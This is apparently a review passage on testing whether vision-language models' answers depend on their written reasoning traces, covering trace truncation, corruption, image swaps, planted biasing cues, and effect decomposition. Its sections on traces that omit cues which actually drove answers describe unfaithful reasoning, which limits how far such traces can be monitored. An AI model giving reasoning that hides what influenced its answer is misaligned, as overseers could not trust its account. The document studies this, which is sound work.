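Even a perfect judge that could see the image would establish only that a trace is sound. To test whether the answer depends on the trace, researchers have to change something and have the model answer again. Most of these experiments use open-weight models because researchers usually need to insert text into a trace and have the model continue from it.

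### What each experiment can show

Suppose a model reads a box's edges as 3, 4 and 5, multiplies them and answers 60. An experimenter could cut the trace off before the multiplication, change the 5 to a 6, insert a whole trace that ends at 72, or keep the trace and show the model a box with edges of 3, 4 and 6.

| Experiment | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace short | The missing steps mattered | The missing steps weren't needed, though earlier ones may have been |
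| Corrupt a step | The answer depends on that step, or the error confused the model | The model didn't use the step, or it noticed the error and repaired it |
| Insert a trace for another answer | The model followed the trace, if it gives that other answer | The answer came from the image or question, or the model rejected the trace |
| Change the image, keep the trace | The image affects the answer directly | The model relied on the trace or the question, or missed the difference |

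It matters which answer the model switches to. If the inserted trace leads to 72, a model that switches from 60 to 72 has followed it, whereas one that switches to 41 may just be confused. Accuracy doesn't separate these cases, because both answers are wrong.

### Direct and mediated effects

An image can affect the answer directly or through what the model writes about it. In causal inference, the second route is called a mediated or indirect effect. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) defines reasoning as faithful when the relevant information passes from the prompt through the trace to the answer, rather than bypassing the trace.

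The following numbers are illustrative. A model answers 100 questions about boxes, and each box has a second version with one edge changed. The experimenter collects the trace the model writes for each version, then pairs each trace with each image. The table shows how many of the 100 answers are correct for the original box.

| | Trace from the original image | Trace from the changed image |
|---|---|---|
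| Original image | 90 | 30 |
| Changed image | 70 | 5 |

Let $Y(i, z)$ be the number in the table for image $i$ and trace $z$, with a prime for the changed version. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(I, z) - Y(I', z') = 90 - 5 = 85$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(I, z) - Y(I', z) = 90 - 70 = 20$$

$$\text{mediated effect} = Y(I, z) - Y(I, z') = 90 - 30 = 60$$

The image influences this model's answers mostly through the trace. The direct and mediated effects add up to 80 rather than 85 because, on some questions, the answer changes only if both the image and the trace change.

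Removing the image and having the model generate a new trace and answer measures only the image's total effect on the answer. For example, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) counts a model as using vision on a question if it answers correctly with the real image and wrongly with a black one. This is a sensible test of whether the model needs the image, but the black image also changes the trace, so the result doesn't show whether the image affected the answer directly or through the trace.

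### Cutting the trace short

*Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that multimodal models often gave their eventual answer the highest probability before writing any steps or within the first few. Instruct models' accuracy changed little with how much of the trace they were allowed to keep, while models trained to reason gained much more from the later steps.

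*From Perception to Integration* (2026) similarly found that models could often answer from a shortened trace, before they would have stopped reasoning on their own. A small detector that ended the reasoning at that point reduced token use and raised average accuracy on two benchmarks, partly because some traces would otherwise have ended without an answer.

In *The Image Still Has a Say*, Pan, Xu and Shen (2026) took multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B had got wrong and measured the probability of each option after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the trace. Before any reasoning, the correct option had an average probability of 0.285, and the wrong option that the model eventually chose had 0.268. After a quarter of the trace, the wrong option led by 0.285 to 0.266. These differences are small, and the wrong option had to overtake eventually because the sample contains only errors. The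 timing is more informative. In 34% of the errors, the wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the middle of the trace. In the rest, the choice settled later, so the second half of the trace may still have mattered.

In text-only arithmetic, the answer can depend heavily on the written steps. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) used problems like "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3". A simple classifier predicted the final answer from Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations with 18% accuracy before the trace began and 97% accuracy during it. Changing the activations for the trace could change the answer, while changing those for the problem statement did not.

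### Changing what the trace contains

A step's influence can be expressed as a number. *LIFT* (2025), which also deals with text-only models, replaces step $r_i$ in a trace $r$ to get an altered trace $r^{(i)}$ and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes:

$$\log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r^{(i)})$$

If changing the 5 to a 6 in the box trace lowers the probability of 60 from 0.9 to 0.1, the score is about 2.2. If the probability stays at 0.9, the score is 0.

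In a 2026 experiment, *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* tested CapImagine, a multimodal model that writes out what it imagines before it answers. Another model rewrote this text so that it led to a wrong conclusion, and CapImagine then completed the response. Its accuracy fell well below random guessing. Confusion alone would tend to push accuracy towards the guessing rate, so the model must often have followed the altered text to the wrong answer.

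Some models also add images to their traces. DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner can zoom in on part of a picture and continue reasoning with the enlarged crop. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) altered the text and the crops separately. They used GPT-4o to insert mistakes into the text and a program to replace each crop with one from elsewhere in the picture. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on two benchmarks that require finding small details in large images.

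| Model | Text altered, V* Bench | Crops replaced, V* Bench | Text altered, HR-Bench 4K | Crops replaced, HR-Bench 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.1 | −1.1 | −13.3 | −0.8 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.2 | −1.6 | −4.5 | −0.1 |
| Trained by Liu and colleagues | −17.8 | −3.7 | −17.8 | −0.6 |

Replacing crops produced no statistically significant changes for DeepEyes or Pixel-Reasoner. Liu and colleagues conclude that these models' answers depend little on the visual part of their reasoning. The researchers also trained their own model, rewarding it for crops from which a judge model could answer the question. Its answers on V* Bench depended somewhat more on the crops.

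Their conclusion about the other models may be too strong. When they replaced a crop, they kept all the text, including anything the model had written after seeing the crop. Suppose a model zooms in on a sign, writes "the sign is red" and answers "red". If they replace the crop but keep that sentence, the model can still get the color from the text, even if it needed the crop to write the sentence. The experiment therefore measures the crop's direct effect on the answer but not its effect through the text.

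### Corrupting images while the model works

Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *See2Think*, let the model continue writing after it received a corrupted image, so their results include both effects. Their benchmark has 1,200 problems in 12 categories, from geometry to robot manipulation. They removed problems that a model could usually solve from a written caption. The tested model can request edits, such as drawing an auxiliary line or highlighting an object, and a separate image editor returns the edited picture. In the corrupted condition, the editor returns a natural-looking picture with task-relevant errors.

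| Model | Accuracy with text reasoning only | With edited images | With corrupted images | Drop from corruption | Drop in 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| OpenAI o3 | 43.5% | 43.8% | 39.3% | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 56.2% | 53.9% | 2.3 | 13.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 38.7% | 35.7% | 34.8% | 0.9 | 17.0 |

Corrupting the images lowered accuracy by over 10 points only in 3D scenes, where the drop averaged 13.6 points across the four models. Over all 1,200 problems, the drop was between 1 and 4.5 points. Outside the 3D scenes, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct scored about two points higher with corrupted images.

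Overall accuracy dropped only slightly, but corruption changed the answer on 33 to 54% of problems, depending on the model. Many of these changes were from one wrong answer to another or from wrong to right. Some may also be ordinary variation between runs, which repeating the uncorrupted condition would measure. Even in the normal condition, the editor often failed to make the requested edit correctly, so corruption sometimes replaced an image that was already incorrect.

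Three of the four models were more accurate without the edited images than with them. A model's answers can therefore depend on its intermediate images even when those images don't help.

The effect can be much larger in a model designed to work with visual content in its trace. *Visual Scaffolding* (2026) describes a model that inserts features from selected parts of the image as it reasons. Replacing half of these with features from elsewhere in the same image lowered accuracy on a path-following task by 50 points, while the outputs stayed about as long and invalid answers rose by only one point. The researchers also changed one block of features while keeping the words that followed it. The model's next choice of where to look changed in 71 of 96 path examples, so the visual content affected that choice independently of the wording.

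### Changing the image under a finished trace

Thinking models often write things like "let me check the figure again". Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether they actually look again in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*. They made 800 pairs of similar images with different correct answers. A model first reasons about one image. The experimenters then add a sentence about checking the image, swap in the other image and let the model continue.

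| Model | Normal accuracy | After the swap | After the swap, if the user asks for a recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1% | 46.6% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0% | 36.6% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1% | 61.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8% | 34.1% | 85.4% |

Accuracy fell in all 15 models. In the six families with both an instruct and a thinking version, the thinking version lost 1.6 to 2.7 times as many points as the instruct version. Models answered questions about either image almost equally well when they started from scratch, so the second image itself didn't cause the drop.

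Shi and colleagues rightly present this as a failure to look again. It is also evidence that the answers depend on the traces, and more so in thinking models. The answers might depend only on the trace's conclusion, because the trace that the model continues from already contains an initial answer. But accuracy fell steadily as the experimenters kept more of the original trace, from 0 to 100%, so part of a trace also seems to have some effect.

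The recheck request shows that the models could still use the new image, and so does another experiment. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. When Shi and colleagues doubled the weights on image tokens after the swap, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8%.

Pan and colleagues found a similar direct effect without changing the trace or asking the model to write more reasoning. They replaced the original image $I$ with a blank, a blurred and an unrelated image, and compared the probability of each answer option $o$:

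$$V(o) = P(o; I) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\tilde{I}} P(o; \tilde{I})$$

A positive $V$ means that the original image makes the option more likely than the replacements do. In the questions the model got wrong, $V$ at the end of the trace averaged 0.074 for the correct option and 0.015 for the wrong option the model chose. The image still favoured the correct answer, but the trace had a stronger effect on the model's choice.

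Their repair method uses this remaining influence. It keeps the trace and regenerates only the final answer, while shifting a limited amount of attention from the end of the trace and from text about the current answer to the quarter of the image tokens that seem most relevant to the question. Accuracy rose in all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, by 2.6 points on average. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the method corrected 7 to 18% of the wrong answers and made 1 to 3% of the right ones wrong.

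So a finished trace does not fully determine the answer, although most wrong answers remained wrong after the repair. The repair can also raise answer accuracy without raising process-qualified accuracy. If a trace concludes B and the repair changes the answer from B to a correct C, the response still fails the process check because its reasoning leads to B.

### Listing the evidence and answering against it

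An answer can also fail to reflect what the trace reports. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, asked questions like "What color is the car?" about photographs with several cars of different colours. The right response is to list the options or ask which car the user means. Under normal conditions, five models gave a single answer to 96 to 100% of 457 such questions.

When the models had to list the candidates first, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 49 to 85% for the other four. The abstract attributes rates above 95% to models that had correctly listed the candidates, but those rates come from the condition without a list. Still, four of the models often listed several cars and then answered as if there were one. Marking the candidates in the image without further instructions helped those four very little. The rate fell to between 8 and 12% when the models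 were told to inspect the marked candidates, judge whether the question identifies one of them, and then decide.

Dai and colleagues call this a process failure, since the models have the evidence and don't act on it. But a model may instead take "the car" to mean the most prominent one, as a person might. Listing did change many answers, which suggests that the answers depended partly on the list, unless the request for a list itself signaled the ambiguity.

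### Biasing cues

Researchers can also plant a cue that shouldn't matter and check whether the trace mentions it. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) used 100 questions about which of two marked objects is closer to the camera. The cues in the text were a hint, asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The cues in the image were a written hint, a thicker box around one object, and the objects' left-right positions. Each question came in two versions, with the cue pointing to the correct answer in one and the incorrect answer in the other.

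If a model answered correctly only when the cue was helpful, GPT-4.1 classified its trace as relying on the cue, mentioning but discarding it, or never mentioning it. Traces from models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned relying on cues far more often than traces from the other models, which almost never did. Even the traces from the models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned image cues less often than text cues, and they hardly ever mentioned box thickness or position. One of these models was OpenAI's o4-mini, for which the researchers had only a summary of the trace, and the summary might have omitted a cue.

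The pattern also appeared with cues that weren't planted. Models often reported using the background to classify birds as water or land birds, but none reported using gender to classify hair colour, though many mentioned it. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models report using a cue when doing so seems reasonable.

A trace that doesn't mention a cue is an incomplete account of the answer, but the answer may still depend on the trace. For example, a thicker box could lead the model to write that an object "appears larger and nearer", and the model could then base its answer on that sentence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) measured how much a hint attributed to a professor affected the answer through the trace and how much it did so apart from the trace. Even when the trace didn't mention the hint, part of the hint's effect came through the trace.

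*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to ordinary objects. An image editor removes one object, such as a backpack, from a picture. If $p_k$ and $p'_k$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the removal, the shift is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

The score is the correlation between this shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. A model scores well if it mentions objects that affect its answer and leaves out those that don't. Across eight open models, reasoning written before the answer averaged 0.20 on one dataset and 0.13 on the other. Explanations written after the answer averaged 0.30 and 0.26.

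These explanations tracked the influential objects better, even though they were written after the answer and so cannot have caused it. This test, like the tests with planted cues, therefore measures how well the text describes what influenced the answer, not whether the answer depends on the text. Editing the pictures also adds noise. When one model reasoned first, removing an object changed its answer in 13.8% of cases, but passing the picture through the editor without removing anything changed it in 8.0%.

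### Can these experiments be trusted?

A model that keeps its answer after someone corrupts its trace may simply have noticed the mistake. *Fragile Thoughts*, a 2026 text-only study, counts staying correct despite corrupted reasoning as robustness and scores it near 1. LIFT's faithfulness score for the same behaviour would be near 0.

When a model still answers correctly after an error is added to its trace, experimenters can partly determine whether it corrected the error or ignored the trace. They can check whether the continuation points out the error, as Yee and colleagues did by hand, or force an immediate answer so that the model cannot write a correction. With multimodal models, they can also hide the image before the answer. If the model then gives the altered trace's answer of 72, but answers 60 when the image is visible, it can use the trace and was using the image to correct it.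 This still wouldn't prove that the original trace produced the original answer.

Edited traces may also be unlike anything the model would write, in which case its reaction is weak evidence of how it normally behaves. Balasubramanian and colleagues avoid editing traces partly for this reason. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) found that a change of style alone could make it harder for a model to recover, which supports the concern, at least for text-only models.

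Controls help separate a test's result from side effects of the intervention. Shi and colleagues repeated their image swap at points where the model had written something like "wait" on its own, and accuracy was about the same or lower. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) replaced a model's stored image data with an identical copy and got exactly the same output, so the replacement procedure itself did not disturb the model. For text, an experimenter can paraphrase a trace without changing its content, or insert a trace the model wrote for a similar question. The inserted trace is natural, although pairing it with the original image is still artificial.

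Balasubramanian and colleagues also object that editing a trace assumes that only the trace influences the answer, when a hidden factor could influence both. That is a good reason not to call a model unfaithful whenever its answer stays the same. But the experiment doesn't need this assumption, because if a hidden factor determines the answer, changing the trace won't change it.

Dependence also does not guarantee quality. CapImagine followed its altered text to wrong answers, and the Qwen thinking models followed their old traces after the image changed. Training a model to maximise dependence could make it follow any text, including its own mistakes.

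### Scoring and testing the same responses

No published study seems to report both a score like process-qualified accuracy and a test of dependence for the same individual responses. Liu and colleagues come fairly close, reporting both kinds of measure for the same three models. On V* Bench, GPT-4o judged the crops relevant to the answer in 50% of DeepEyes's responses and 26% of Pixel-Reasoner's. Yet replacing the crops lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points for DeepEyes and 1.6 points for Pixel-Reasoner, so DeepEyes's crops didn't affect its answers more, even though they were judged relevant more often. These averages don't show whether the responses with relevant crops were the ones that depended on them.

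Yan and colleagues come closest. They had GPT-5.4 rate how much each response used information from the edited image, and compared this rating with the drop in accuracy when the image was corrupted.

| Rated use of the image | Loss of accuracy, all problems | Loss of accuracy, 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.3 points (a gain) | 3.5 points |
| 0.5 | 3.4 points | 10.3 points |
| 1 | 3.1 points | 15.5 points |

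In 3D scenes, reading the response usefully indicated how much the answers depended on the image. Elsewhere the relationship was weak or irregular. The rating also covers only whether the model used the image, not whether its reasoning was valid.

*Be Faithful When Response* (2026) uses both kinds of test to select training data. A trace must get full marks from a judge model on four criteria and also score above zero on a causal measure. This is a reasonable filter, but comparing the two tests would require keeping the traces that pass one and fail the other.

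DynaSolidGeo would suit such a comparison well, because its programs can generate the same question with different lengths. For each right answer $a$, a judge that can see the figure would score the trace, and people would check a sample of the scores. The model would then answer a version of the question with a different solution, which provides a trace $z'$ that it wrote itself. It would also answer the original question again, which provides a second trace $z''$ that leads to $a$. The experimenter would insert each trace under the original question and figure, $x$, and force an immediate answer. Dependence is then

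$$D = P(a \mid x, z'') - P(a \mid x, z')$$

Using $z''$ instead of the original trace ensures that both traces are replacements. Repeating the test without the traces' final lines would show whether the model uses the steps or just copies the result, and repeating it with the figure hidden would help identify error correction.

The main comparison is between $D$ for responses that pass the process test and $D$ for those that fail. If $D$ is much higher for passing responses, the judge's score is useful evidence about whether the answer depends on the trace. If $D$ is the same for both groups, the score measures only the quality of the text.

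The experiment needs a model that allows inserted traces and has enough right answers with passing traces and with failing ones. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking would be a poor choice, since only 0.2% of its right answers had failing traces. InternVL3-78B had about 145 right answers with passing traces and 75 with failing ones. If about half the answers in each group depended on their traces, the margin of error for the difference would be around 14 percentage points. Generating ten times as many questions would reduce it to 4 to 5 points.
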